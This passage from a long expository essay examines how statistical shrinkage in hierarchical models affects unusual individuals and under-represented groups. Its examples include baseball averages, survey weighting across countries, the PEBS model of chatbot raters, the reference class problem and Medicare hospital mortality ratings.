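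The harm to one unit can be much larger than in these examples. If w is fixed, the harm has no upper limit, because the bias grows with distance. The James–Stein rule limits the harm by estimating the weight from the data, so a very distant outlier increases S and weakens the pull on everybody. But Efron and Morris point out that one unit's expected squared error can still reach about k/4 times what it would be without shrinkage. The worst case is a single outlier when all the other units are at the centre. In a pool of a thousand people, that person's expected squared error could be about 250 times as large.

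Whether shrinkage treats an unusual person well also depends on how one defines the comparison group. Among people whose nine answers average 90, the average true value is 82, and the shrunken estimate has an expected squared error of 80, against 144 for their own means. Among people whose *true value* is 90, the expected squared error is 128 with shrinkage and 100 without. Both calculations are correct, but a modeller sees only answers, never true values, which is a strong reason to use the first. Still, someone whose true value is 90 can fairly reply that the model's errors about people like them are larger, on average, than if it had accepted their answers.

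### A choice of goal

Vassend and colleagues think that Stein's theorem has a philosophical consequence, which they call holistic pragmatism. They argue that when an estimation problem has several parts, choosing whether to minimise error across the whole problem or within each part is a practical decision.

Vassend and colleagues imagine two people, Ms. Multi-Tasker and Mr. One-at-a-Timer, who want to estimate the same three quantities from the same evidence and background knowledge. Ms. Multi-Tasker wants the lowest total error, while Mr. One-at-a-Timer cares about each quantity for its own sake. According to Vassend and colleagues, Ms. Multi-Tasker should shrink the estimates and Mr. One-at-a-Timer should keep them separate, even though they agree on the facts. This conflicts with evidentialism, the view that only evidence should determine what one believes. Pascal also let goals influence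 belief when he argued that the prospect of heaven is a reason to believe in God, but in this example both people's goal is accuracy, and they differ only over whether to add up the errors.

The argument for keeping the estimates separate is weaker than it appears in this story. For a single quantity, any rule that is more accurate than the plain measurement for some true values is less accurate for others. Statisticians therefore call the plain measurement admissible. As Vassend and colleagues acknowledge, admissibility is a weak requirement. A model that ignored the data and answered 50 for everyone would also be admissible, because no rule can be more accurate than it when the true value is exactly 50. Mr. One-at-a-Timer can therefore use shrinkage, which will probably improve each estimate if the three quantities are likely to be close together.

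Vassend and colleagues also accept this. They say that one objectively ought to pool if the true values are close enough that no single estimate gets much worse, as with average heights in the countries of northern Europe. The choice of goal matters when pooling lowers the total error but substantially raises the error for some units. In their view, how similar units must be before pooling is safe for each of them is still an important open problem in statistics.

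Adding up squared errors also assumes that an error about one person counts as much as an equal error about another. A modeller can drop that assumption and still benefit from shrinkage, since Lawrence Brown showed in 1975 that Stein's result holds for many ways of weighting the errors. Whether errors about minorities should count for more is a moral question, and the mathematics doesn't settle it.

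Some statisticians reject the whole comparison. *Why the Decision Theoretic Perspective Misrepresents Frequentist Inference* (2012) argues that Stein's result discredits admissibility as a standard and leaves ordinary separate estimation untouched. Vassend and colleagues attribute to Aris Spanos the related argument that estimation is meant to pinpoint the true value, which rules out any deliberately biased method. They reply that nobody pinpoints a true value with finite data, so it is reasonable to prefer a smaller expected error. This reply is convincing for moral surveys, where a person may answer only a dozen questions, but it doesn't settle whether the expected error should be averaged over everybody.

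### The conflict with Bayesian belief

Many Bayesians treat a probability as a rational degree of belief. If such a Bayesian thinks that several quantities are unrelated, so that knowing one wouldn't help to estimate another, the expected total error splits into a separate term for each quantity, and minimising each term minimises the total. This Bayesian gains nothing by pooling batting averages with Chicago's cars. Vassend and colleagues conclude that holistic pragmatism is incompatible with this kind of Bayesianism, because holistic pragmatism recommends pooling to anyone who wants a low total error, even if they don't believe that the quantities are close together.

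They describe a second conflict, over when to change your mind. Suppose that on Monday you want each estimate to be accurate, and on Tuesday you want the total error to be low. Under holistic pragmatism, you should change your estimates overnight, although you have learned nothing. Bayesians who update their probabilities only on new evidence can't do this.

A Bayesian could object that Stein's theorem uses the wrong measure of accuracy. It holds the true values fixed and averages the error over all the data that might have arisen, whereas a Bayesian wants the best estimate given the data that did arise. Vassend and colleagues say that few Bayesians completely dismiss averages over possible data. Another possible reply is to treat probabilities as tools, so that a statistician could use a prior distribution that pulls the estimates together without believing that the true values are similar.

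*Reversing the Stein Effect* (2012) raises a different objection to shrinkage without prior knowledge. Stein's theorem assumes a centre that doesn't depend on the data in an arbitrary way. The paper shows that if a statistician picks the centre at random from a region around the measurements, shrinkage can increase the expected total error. It concludes that a shrinkage estimate is only as good as the prior information behind it. Vassend and colleagues respond that the centre only needs to be stable from one dataset to the next. That seems right, and the average of many people's answers is stable enough. Prior knowledge still affects the size of the gain, which is small when the centre is far from most of the true values.

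In 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected to a hierarchical model because schools, and the students in them, differ widely. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) gives the reply most useful for value models, which is that exchangeable doesn't mean identical. A hierarchical model allows units to differ, and knowledge about how they differ belongs in the model. How much to pool then depends on the subject matter, such as how much people's views on euthanasia vary, which data can help to estimate.

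This removes most of the conflict in ordinary cases. A modeller who pools answers to one question usually believes that people resemble one another to some degree. Given that belief and no other information about a person, the shrunken estimate is the best guess for that person as well as the best contribution to the total. The remaining disagreement is about what the estimate should guarantee. The best guess is accurate on average over the people who might have given those answers, but an unusual person may want assurance that the expected error won't be large even if their true value is far from the centre.

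### Capping the movement

Efron and Morris proposed the first remedy, which they call limited translation. The modeller computes the usual shrunken estimate but doesn't let it move more than a set distance from the person's own mean. This limit rarely affects people near the centre, and the estimates for people far from the centre keep most of their distance from it.

The cap limits the harm because it limits the bias. For someone far from the centre, the expected squared error can't rise much above V plus the square of the cap. On the approval scale, with nine answers per person and a cap of 4 points, a person whose true value is 90 has an expected squared error of about 115, compared with 128 under full shrinkage and 100 with none. For a true value of 100, the capped error is about 116, compared with 164 under full shrinkage. The average error over everyone is 84 with the cap, 80 under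 full shrinkage and 100 with none, so the capped rule keeps about four-fifths of the improvement from full shrinkage.

In the baseball data, full shrinkage had moved Clemente's average by 1.56 standard errors. Efron and Morris tried capping the move at 0.68 standard errors, a limit chosen to keep 80 percent of the expected savings. The worst possible expected error for one player fell from 4.60 times to 1.52 times the error without shrinkage. The prediction for Clemente became .351, close to his actual .346. The total error rose from 5.0 with full shrinkage to 5.8, but it was 4.5 with a looser cap designed to keep 90 percent of the savings.

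But the cap also limited a correction that Munson's estimate needed. His estimate had the largest error in the set, and the error grew as the cap tightened. A cap limits the correction for everyone whose data look extreme, including people who were only unlucky or careless.

In *Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators*, Ghosh and colleagues (2009) extend the method to cases where each unit has several values to estimate, as when a value model gives each person a set of moral weights. They measure how far a unit lies from the average across all its values together and reduce the pull when that distance passes a threshold. They prove that the average expected error is a weighted mix of the errors under full shrinkage and no shrinkage. The modeller can therefore first choose how much of the error reduction from full shrinkage to give up, say 10 percent, and calculate the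 threshold from that. The theorem assumes that the true values are normally distributed, and the modeller must still judge how large a sacrifice is reasonable.

### Assuming that exceptional people are more common

The usual rule moves everyone toward the centre by the same proportion of their distance from it because it assumes a normal distribution, in which people far from the centre are very rare. Raising τ² doesn't solve the problem, because it weakens the pull on ordinary people too. In *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, Pericchi and Perez (2026) replace the normal distribution with heavier-tailed ones, in which exceptional values are more likely.

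With a double exponential distribution, the pull grows with distance and then levels off, much as it does under a cap. With a Cauchy distribution, which has even heavier tails, the pull grows at first and then fades, so an estimate based on sufficiently extreme data barely moves. Near the centre, both pull slightly harder than the normal distribution does.

Pericchi and Perez tried these distributions on the 1970 baseball season. The table compares one of their models with the earlier rules for three players who had extreme starts.

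| Prediction | Clemente | Munson | Alvis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own average after 45 at-bats | .400 | .178 | .156 |
| Full shrinkage | .290 | .244 | .239 |
| Cap of 0.68 standard errors | .351 | .218 | .194 |
| Cauchy distribution | .314 | .238 | .226 |
| Actual average, rest of season | .346 | .316 | .200 |

Both alternatives gave better predictions than full shrinkage for Clemente, who stayed well above average, and Alvis, who stayed well below it, but worse predictions for Munson. Total error was 5 percent lower with the Cauchy distribution than with full shrinkage. Another model did best overall, with total error 7 percent lower than with full shrinkage, but it predicted .291 for Clemente, so its advantage did not come from protecting him from shrinkage. Eighteen players in one season are too few to show which distribution is right. Two standard measures of predictive fit were slightly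 better for the normal distribution.

Pericchi and Perez also show that assuming a Cauchy distribution gives the same estimates as keeping a normal distribution and penalising errors about people far from the centre more heavily. A modeller might therefore adopt heavy tails because unusual people are common, which is a factual claim, or because errors about them matter more, which is a moral one. Because the estimates are the same either way, a developer who uses this method should say which reason applies.

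If people's views really are normally distributed, a model that assumes heavy tails loses some total accuracy because it gives extreme data too much weight. It also does badly when the noise itself has heavy tails. Some respondents misread a question or click at random, and the model will treat the extreme answers that result as real convictions.

### Giving each person a separate weight

Giacomini, Lee and Sarpietro (2026), in *Individual Shrinkage for Random Effects*, describe the usual shrinkage methods as subject to a "tyranny of the majority". The James–Stein rule gives every individual's own data the same weight, which suits typical individuals but can produce a large bias for outliers. The paper's rule still moves each individual's estimate toward a common mean, but it calculates the weight only from that individual's own history.

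A few observations are not enough to estimate the ideal weight well, so Giacomini and colleagues choose one that avoids large mistakes. The regret of a weight is the extra expected error it causes compared with the best weight, which the modeller could find only by knowing how far the person really is from the centre. The minimax regret rule picks the weight whose greatest possible regret is smallest. In practice it gives

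w = 1 − 1/√(1 + R)

R is the largest squared distance between any of the person's answers and the centre, divided by the estimated variance of the person's own mean. The modeller estimates this variance from the differences between successive answers.

Suppose two people each answer twice on the approval scale, with a centre of 50. One answers 70 and 80, the other 50 and 100, so both average 75. The common weight from the earlier example would put them both at 62. Under the individual rule, the consistent person gets a weight of 0.84 and an estimate of 71, and the inconsistent person a weight of 0.55 and an estimate of 64. The individual rule therefore pulls people with steady, unusual views less far toward the centre.

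But two answers are poor evidence of consistency. If everyone's answers have the same noise, with a standard deviation of 30 points, about 19 percent of people will give two answers within 10 points of each other by chance, and the rule would treat them as unusually consistent. Somebody who gave the same answer twice would get a weight of 1 and no shrinkage, unless both answers were exactly at the centre. A hierarchical model avoids this mistake by estimating the noise from everybody's answers. The individual rule doesn't use that information, and it can't be applied when each person answers only once.

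In simulations by Giacomini and colleagues, the James–Stein rule had a lower average error than the individual weights when true values were normally distributed, and a higher one when the distribution had heavier tails. Both differences were small. The individual weights did better for people in the far tails and, in most of the simulations, for those near the centre too. They still pull estimates toward a common centre, so they don't help people whose answers are too inconsistent to get a high weight.

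Giacomini and colleagues also applied the rule to an experiment in which researchers sent fictitious job applications to large American employers under male and female names. For 72 firms observed in five waves, they predicted the gap between each firm's contact rates for men and women. The average squared error was 0.00294 with individual weights, 0.00297 with each firm's own average and no shrinkage, and 0.00312 with the James–Stein rule. The choice of method had more effect on which firms would be accused of discrimination. With individual weights, 4.3 percent of firms had a predicted gap of more than five percentage points in favour of men, compared with 1.4 percent under a standard method that estimates the whole distribution of firms and shrinks toward it.

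## Who is pulled, how far and toward whose average

Limits on shrinkage change how far an estimate moves toward the centre, but not where the centre is. The modeller usually calculates the centre from the answers of the same people whose estimates are being shrunk, and some of them influence it far more than others. How far a person's estimate moves therefore depends on how much data they supplied, how far their answers lie from the centre, and how much their data counted in calculating it.

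### Data, distance and influence

An estimate moves a fraction of its distance to the centre, and the fraction shrinks as the amount of data grows. On the earlier approval scale from 0 to 100, with a centre of 50, an estimate based on a single answer of 60 moves 7 points, while one based on 36 answers averaging 90 moves only 2. The estimate for an unusual person with many answers can therefore move less than the estimate for a fairly typical person with few.

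Where everybody moves depends on who influences the centre. Suppose 90 people answer once each and average 60, while 10 people answer 36 times each and average 40. The centre is 58 if every person counts equally, but 44 if every answer does, because the 10 frequent contributors supply 360 of the 450 answers. With a centre of 44, the model moves somebody who answered 60 once to 49, just below the midpoint of the scale, but moves a frequent contributor at 40 by only a fifth of a point.

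Hierarchical models fall in between, usually counting each person toward the centre in proportion to w. Here each frequent contributor counts about three times as much as each of the others, and the centre is 55. This is the most accurate choice if the number of answers people give is unrelated to their views. But if people who feel strongly about an issue answer more often, the centre moves toward their views, and shrinkage also affects them least.

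### Minorities and under-represented groups

A group is under-represented when its share of the data is smaller than its share of the population, which can happen whether or not the group is a minority. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries. The United Arab Emirates supplied 9.5 percent of the respondents but has less than half a percent of the countries' combined population. India, the most populous of the 13 countries and the most under-represented, supplied 9.1 percent of the respondents but has about 47 percent of the population.

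The PRISM dataset of chatbot ratings has a similar imbalance. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited samples in the United Kingdom and the United States that roughly match the census, so ethnic minorities in those two countries are represented about in proportion to their population. Most other countries have few participants. In the follow-up study, *PRISM-X* (2026), 47 percent of the 530 participants lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, which have about 5 percent of the world's people.

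Reweighting can correct under-representation, but a minority still has little influence on the average even when its share of the data matches its share of the population. Kirk and colleagues showed this by letting samples of 100 Americans choose one chatbot for everybody. All-white samples tended to choose a chatbot that suited the whole population slightly better than a representative sample's choice, but suited non-white participants less well. Someone who looked only at the population average would have preferred the all-white samples.

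### Two regions and three centres

Suppose the average approval of some practice is 70 in region A, which supplies 90 percent of the respondents, and 30 in region B, which supplies the other 10 percent. Within each region, people's true approval has a variance of 400, and the noise in a single answer has a variance of 900. A person from B answers once, giving a score of 30.

The model could move this person toward the average of all respondents (66), the average of the two regions (50), or B's own average (30). The choice also affects w. The variance around either of the first two averages is more than 400 because it includes the gap between the regions, which adds 144 if every respondent counts equally and 400 if each region does.

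| Centre | w | Estimate for a person in B who answers 30 | Estimate for a person in A who answers 70 | Typical error in A | Typical error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents (66) | 0.38 | 52 | 68 | 17 | 28 |
| Regions count equally (50) | 0.47 | 41 | 59 | 21 | 21 |
| The person's own region | 0.31 | 30 | 70 | 17 | 17 |

Pulling the estimate toward the average of all respondents turns the person's disapproval into mild approval. The same happens to B as a whole, because its members' answers average 30 but their estimates average 52. If 100 people from B answer once each, their plain average has a standard error of less than 4 points, but the average of their shrunken estimates is 22 points too high. Averaging across the group cancels out individual noise but not the pull toward a common centre, which moves most of the group in the same direction.

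Counting the regions equally helps B and hurts A. Which of the two common centres is more accurate depends on how the modeller weights the errors. If every respondent counts equally, the average squared error is 339 with the centre at 66 and 424 with the centre at 50. If each region counts equally, it is 538 and 424, respectively. Each centre has the lower error under the weighting that produced it, so total accuracy can't settle the choice.

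Using each region's own average does better than either alternative on both measures, with an average squared error of 277. This requires knowing each person's region and having enough respondents from it to estimate its average well.

### What counts as a global average

An average over respondents depends on whom the researchers recruited, while an average over countries gives each country equal weight, and weighting by population gives each person equal weight. Van Liemt and colleagues asked people which three social identities matter most to their culture. The share who chose religion or tradition ranges from 32 percent in Italy and South Korea to 71 percent in Cameroon. The average is 48 percent if respondents count equally, 50 percent if countries do, and about 54 percent if countries are weighted by population.

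Van Liemt and colleagues write that they weighted the combined sample by population, but the total they report, 48 percent, matches the average over respondents. Their totals for five other identities also match the respondent averages. Readers often can't tell from the label "total" or "global" which average a study used, and the methods section may describe a different one.

Survey organisations disagree about how to weight countries by default. National samples tend to be similar in size although populations vary enormously, so the European Social Survey supplies a population weight, as CESSDA's *Weights of survey data* explains. Kaminska (2020), in *Guide to Using Weights and Sample Design Indicators with ESS Data*, recommends a weight that includes population size for every analysis of that survey. The World Values Survey offers both a weight that scales each country's sample to the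 same size and a population weight. IHSN's catalogue entry for the Philippines, *World Values Survey* (2024), gives each of 1,200 respondents a weight of 0.83, which scales the country to 1,000. Its entry for Chile, *World Values Survey* (2023), lists a population weight that makes each of 1,000 respondents stand for 18,730 people.

An analyst who uses neither weight still makes a choice. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the latest wave of the survey has more than 1,000 respondents in each of 66 countries and regions. Since the samples are broadly similar in size, a plain average over respondents comes close to counting countries equally. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) states that it weights countries equally, not by population or AI use, when it averages its scores for AI models. A developer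 who wants to serve existing customers might prefer weights based on use, but those would favour countries where more people can afford the product.

Weighting by population is the simplest to justify morally, because each person counts once. But one large country can dominate both the average and the noise. In the 13-country survey, 514 Indian respondents would carry nearly half the weight, and the average over all 5,629 respondents would be only about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 1,900. Population weighting can also reverse who loses. If region B had 80 percent of the combined population, the population-weighted centre would be 38, and someone from A who answered 70 once would end up at 51.

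Weighting countries equally stops large countries from outweighing small ones, but it makes the result depend on where the borders are. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out that splitting one perspective into two increases its influence under equal weighting, even though nobody has changed their mind. If region B became two countries with the same views, the centre in the example would fall from 50 to 43. If region A became four countries, the centre would rise to 62.

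Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, compared ways of weighting groups inside countries. They had language models predict how demographic groups in a country would answer a survey question, combined the predictions, and compared the result with the country's real answers. Weighting the groups equally gave slightly better predictions than weighting them by population, with errors 0.5 to 3 percent lower across four language models. This is surprising, since larger groups contribute more to a country's answers. Wu and colleagues found that the predictions were worse for the groups with more weight, which helps explain the result. Their population weights were also rough, because they assumed that traits such as age and religion are unrelated. The result shows that equal weights can compensate for other errors in a model, but not that an equal average over groups better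 describes what a country thinks.

A model can also get the overall average right while being wrong about every group. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, one group chooses an option 80 percent of the time and another group of equal size chooses it 20 percent of the time. A model that swaps the two figures still predicts the correct overall average of 50 percent, but it is off by 60 points for each group.

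### Reweighting a group with little data

Applying the chosen weights in full may not give the most accurate model. In *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) give the example of a medical model for a region where a minority makes up 30 percent of the patients but only 10 percent of the training data. Raising the group's weight to 30 percent removes the bias but makes the model depend more on a few noisy records. Asiaee and Aryan show that, under their assumptions, the best weight lies between the group's share of the data and its share of the population. It is closer to the group's data share when the group has few records, and closer to its population share when the groups differ greatly.

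The same calculation works for an average. Suppose the modeller wants the two regions to count equally. With 100 respondents, 10 of them from B, the most accurate weight for B is 47 percent, which puts the centre at 51. With 10 respondents, one of them from B, the most accurate weight is 31 percent, which puts the centre at 58. Asiaee and Aryan ran a simulation in which the smaller group had 10 percent of the training data and made up half of the target population. A weight of about 30 percent gave the lowest error, though the gain over the other weights was small compared with the variation between runs.

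When regions differ as much as A and B, even a modest sample therefore makes nearly full correction worthwhile. But when data are very scarce, the rule gives an under-represented group less influence than the modeller thinks it should have. The modeller can instead give the group that influence and accept a noisier centre, or collect more data.

Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study how to collect data when one model must serve two groups. They treat the weight given to each group's errors as a choice about welfare. If one group has 90 percent of the population, a planner might give its errors a weight of 0.9, or choose 0.5 so that the smaller group isn't overshadowed. They show that a model fitted to limited data can raise one group's error while lowering the other's, so the result may not reflect the weights the planner chose. When the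 groups are similar, the planner should collect more data from the group that has more weight and whose characteristics vary more. When the groups are very different and the planner doesn't already know how those characteristics are distributed, the two samples should be closer to equal in size, even if one group has more weight.

### How a thinly sampled region moves its members

Adding a regional level to the model reduces the problem in the two-region example, but only if the region has enough respondents. If it has few, the model pulls the region's average toward the world average, and the estimates for its members move with it. The table shows the estimate for the person from B who answered 30 once. In each row, the answers from B average 30 and a tenth of all respondents are from B.

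| Respondents from B | B's average, world average 66 | The person, world average 66 | B's average, world average 50 | The person, world average 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 52 | 45 | 41 |
| 4 | 55 | 47 | 39 | 36 |
| 10 | 47 | 42 | 35 | 33 |
| 100 | 33 | 32 | 31 | 30 |

With a single respondent, adding the regional level doesn't change the estimates. With 100, the person's estimate stays close to 30 whichever world average the modeller uses. The dispute over how to define a global average therefore matters most for regions with few respondents. The model can place people there close to the views of people elsewhere, even when their answers are typical of their own region.

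A person who answers more questions is also pulled less toward the average. Someone from B who answers 36 times and averages 30 is estimated at 31, even if the region has only four respondents and the world average is 66. A long survey of a handful of people solves the problem of too few answers per person, but still leaves too few people per region.

These figures assume that the modeller knows how much regions differ. Data from two regions can't show this reliably, and if the modeller underestimates the difference, the model will pull B's average too far. Wu and Bodhwani accept partial pooling for groups with few respondents if the modeller states its assumptions. They also suggest reporting how many people each estimate is based on.

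### A test on people who rate chatbots

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied partial pooling to PRISM's ratings of AI answers, which run from 0 to 100. Raters use this scale differently. One rater may give a decent answer 50 where another gives it 80, and some raters use only a narrow part of the scale. PEBS keeps one reward model for everybody and describes each rater by a straight line:

rating = slope × reward model's score + offset

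The offset measures how generous the rater is, and the slope measures how strongly the rater's scores rise with the model's. PEBS estimates both from the rater's own ratings, then shrinks each toward a population value with the usual formula.

The raters with the most data have the most influence on that population value. PEBS weights each rater by 1/V, and PRISM raters supplied between 6 and 144 ratings. If the reward model's scores vary equally for both, a rater with 144 ratings counts 24 times as much toward the common slope as a rater with 6. Weighting by w would reduce this ratio to about four. Judging by the noise level Raj reports for the raters with the least data, their slopes move about 80 percent of the way to the common slope, and the slope of a rater with 144 ratings would move about 14 percent.

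Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 raters by hiding a fifth of each person's ratings at a time and predicting them from the rest.

| Method | Prediction error in points | Compared with one line for everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's scores without adjustment | 27.13 | 6.3% higher |
| One line for everybody | 25.52 | |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | 7.02% lower |
| PEBS | 23.33 | 8.58% lower |

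Most of the improvement comes from fitting a separate line to each rater. Shrinking those lines toward the average lowered the error by only another 1.7 percent. Compared with one line for everybody, shrinking only the offsets gained 7.46 percent and shrinking only the slopes gained 0.74 percent, so PEBS mainly estimates how generous each rater is.

The gain fell to 7.55 percent when Raj predicted each person's later ratings from earlier ones, and to 5.88 percent when the test hid whole conversations. On the second test, a rival method that groups raters by learned types gained more, 8.13 percent. On PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful AI answers were, PEBS lowered the error by 9.66 percent. Raj also tried PEBS on HelpSteer2, treating its five quality scales as raters because the dataset doesn't identify individuals. With two of the underlying language models, the error on one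 scale more than doubled. That test involves no differences between people, but it shows that the method depends on a sound reward model.

### Who gains and who loses

The appendix compares PEBS with complete pooling, which fits one line for everybody. PEBS made predictions better for 1,002 raters (71.9 percent) and worse for 392 (28.1 percent). Predictions for the 392 got worse because PEBS moved these raters away from the common line based on their own noisy ratings, so pulling them all the way to the average would have worked better. Raj instead presents the figures as the usual trade-off of shrinkage, in which people with unusual true values lose.

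The comparison with separate lines is the relevant one for judging whether the pull harms raters. PEBS predicted better than a rater's own line for 77.3 percent of raters, so shrinkage made predictions worse for up to 22.7 percent. Some of those raters will have done worse by chance, since the hidden ratings are noisy too. Raj doesn't report whether predictions get worse more often for minorities or people from thinly sampled countries.

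PEBS did worse than a common line for everybody at around three ratings per person and better from five onward, while separate lines needed 20 ratings to match it. With the right variances, partial pooling should beat the common line on average even at three ratings, so PEBS probably misjudges how uncertain such short records are. Raj recommends using the common line until a rater has supplied five ratings.

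PEBS is only indirect evidence about moral views because it adjusts for how raters use the scale without changing the model's ranking of answers. As long as every slope is positive, all raters get the shared reward model's ranking, so they remain completely pooled on which answer is better. The adjusted and unadjusted models both picked the preferred answer in 68.34 percent of pairs. If the shared model scores an answer that defends euthanasia above one that condemns it, and a rater prefers the one that condemns it, PEBS can estimate that the rater marks harshly but will still predict that they prefer the defence.

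A negative slope would be an exception, since a rater with one tends to dislike what the shared model scores highly. Shrinkage pulls such raters toward agreement with everybody else, and only one of the 1,394 raters still had a negative slope afterwards. Raj also tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English predicted how people use the scale. Only gender did, and it explained less than 2 percent of the variation in offsets. Moving raters toward regional averages would therefore hardly have helped with differences in scale use, but this finding is little evidence of whether it would help with moral disagreement.

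Adjusted scores can still affect what an AI system learns, because some training methods use the size of a score as well as the ranking. In two further experiments, Raj relabeled the training data with the adjusted scores and retrained a language model. The model then picked the preferred answer 9 and 13 percentage points more often for people who were not in its training data.

Raj notes that estimates for raters with few ratings move most and that these raters may come disproportionately from under-represented populations, and recommends auditing minority raters whenever a decision depends on rare but genuine extremes. The audit should check the direction of the errors as well as their size. In the two-region example, moving estimates for people from B toward the average of all respondents lowers their typical error from 30 points to 28, so an audit that checked only size would show a small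 benefit. But it also shifts their average error from zero to 22 points toward the views of region A.

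## Choosing the group whose average serves as the centre

In the two-region example, giving region B its own centre worked because the modeller knew only each person's region. Real people also belong to groups defined by faith, language, class and generation, each with its own average. Using the average of too broad a group can hide real differences between the groups within it, as happened with American hospitals, but a narrower group's average can become a stereotype.

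### Exchangeability

A hierarchical model moves people toward a shared centre because it treats their true values as exchangeable, meaning that the modeller's probabilities stay the same however the names are shuffled. If the modeller thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Ana approves of divorce and Ben doesn't, the chance that Ben approves and Ana doesn't must also be 20 percent. In the 1930s the statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that, for a series of people that could go on indefinitely, this symmetry is equivalent to treating each person's value as an independent draw from one distribution of unknown shape. The mean of that distribution is the centre.

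Exchangeability depends on what the modeller knows. Two strangers identified only by number are exchangeable even if one is a monk and the other a divorce lawyer. Once the modeller learns which is which, and has reason to think it matters, they no longer are. The modeller can then assume exchangeability only among people who share the relevant traits, and let the centre depend on those traits:

centre for a person = overall average + an adjustment for each known trait

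A trait is worth using to define the group only if it predicts the views in question. In the PRISM ratings, for instance, demographics explained so little about how raters used the scale that adjusting for them would hardly have helped.

### One person, several averages

The choice of traits leads to the reference class problem. Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that a statement or event can belong to several classes, and its probability can change with the class. Suppose somebody answers 60 once on the approval scale from 0 to 100, and people vary around each group's average with a variance of 400. A single answer has a noise variance of 900, as before.

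| Centre | Group average | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | 35 | 43 |
| Language | 40 | 46 |
| Faith | 45 | 50 |
| Class | 55 | 57 |
| Generation | 65 | 63 |

All five averages are correct, and the person belongs to all five groups. Yet the estimate ranges from mild disapproval to mild approval.

Philosophers usually treat this as a difficulty for frequentists, who define probability by how often something happens in a class of cases. Hájek argues that other interpretations have their own versions of the problem, including the subjectivist interpretation that many Bayesians hold. A modeller therefore can't escape it by calling the centre a prior belief. Hájek proposes that probabilities are always relative to something, so the chance that a person approves given their nation and the chance given their faith can both be right. This removes the contradiction, but Hájek concedes that it leaves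 the practical problem of which probability to rely on.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics, but narrower classes contain fewer people, which makes their statistics less reliable. A survey that covers 100 countries and records eight faiths, five classes, four generations and two sexes divides people into 32,000 groups. With 100,000 respondents, that leaves about three people per group. A hierarchical model can reduce this problem by estimating a separate adjustment for each nation, faith and so on, shrinking the uncertain ones, and adding them up. This assumes that being Catholic shifts a person's views by the same amount in Poland as in Brazil, and someone still has to decide which traits to record and how to divide people by them.

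*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem across a whole population, though they can't solve it for one individual. Suppose one model uses national averages, another uses religious averages, and their estimates differ by at least 15 points for 5,000 people. Those people form a group large enough to check. If the first model's estimate is always the higher one, the group's average answer can't match both models' average estimates, so the modeller learns that at least one model needs correcting. The modeller can't run this check on a single person who has answered once.

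### Small hospitals and the national average

The best-documented dispute over a centre concerns Hospital Compare, a website where Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, rated hospitals. Its measures included the share of each hospital's heart-attack patients who died within 30 days. *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), a report Medicare commissioned from a committee of statisticians, gives the example of a hospital with two such patients. Its observed death rate can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, but its true rate is very likely between 5 and 25 percent, so some shrinkage is necessary.

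In Medicare's model, a patient's risk of death depended on their age and health plus an effect for the hospital. The model drew every hospital effect from the same normal distribution, whatever the hospital's size or staffing. A hospital with few patients therefore got an estimate close to the national average. But researchers had repeatedly found that death rates tend to be higher at hospitals that treat few cases, even after adjusting for how ill the patients are.

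Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) tested the model on 208,157 heart-attack patients at 3,629 hospitals. It significantly underestimated death rates at small hospitals, and its predictions improved when they added the number of heart-attack patients each hospital treated.

In *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (2017), George, Ročková and colleagues used records of 377,615 patients at 4,289 hospitals to examine whether a model's finding that small hospitals have average death rates is "a discovery or an assumption". They concluded that the finding is mistaken. Each small hospital has too few patients to reveal the error, which shows only when their data are combined.

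George and colleagues fitted several models to two years of data and tested them on the following six months. During that time, 1,302 patients went to the 20% of hospitals with the fewest heart-attack cases. The researchers matched each of these patients with five of similar age and health at the 20% of hospitals with the most cases. They then compared the actual deaths with each model's predictions.

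| | Small hospitals | Similar patients at large hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Observed death rate | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Medicare's model, with one national centre | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Centre that depends on the number of cases | 28.4% | 20.7% |

Medicare's model shrank a real gap of 8.5 percentage points to an estimated 1.5. Letting the centre vary with the number of cases restored almost all of the gap.

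The new centres also changed how individual hospitals were classified. Medicare's model classified all 1,116 hospitals in the quarter with the fewest cases as average. The most detailed model in the paper also accounted for nurses and trainee doctors per bed and whether a hospital could perform certain heart procedures. It classified 906 of these hospitals as having high mortality.

The choice of centre matters less for hospitals with more data. *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings* (Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of centre for 115,084 patients who had a heart valve replaced at 1,166 hospitals. At hospitals with fewer than 25 cases, 1.90 times as many patients died as their health would predict, but with a national centre the median estimate of this ratio was 1.02. The two methods produced different star ratings for 29 percent of these hospitals,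 compared with 9 to 11 percent of larger ones.

Glance and colleagues conclude that Medicare's method doesn't distort the star ratings of hospitals above its cutoff of 25 cases. That may be too generous, because they assigned stars separately under each method. Stars rank hospitals relative to one another, so the ratings can agree even when the estimated death rates don't. For hospitals with 25 to 49 cases, the observed ratio was 1.37, but the median estimate with a national centre was 0.98.

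### The case against peer-group centres

A centre based on the number of cases can be unfair to good small hospitals. Such a hospital can't easily show that it is good with few patients, and the model moves it toward the poor record of other small hospitals. George and colleagues accept that it may not get the ranking it deserves. They suggest reporting the uncertainty around each estimate and adding traits to the model that distinguish the better small hospitals.

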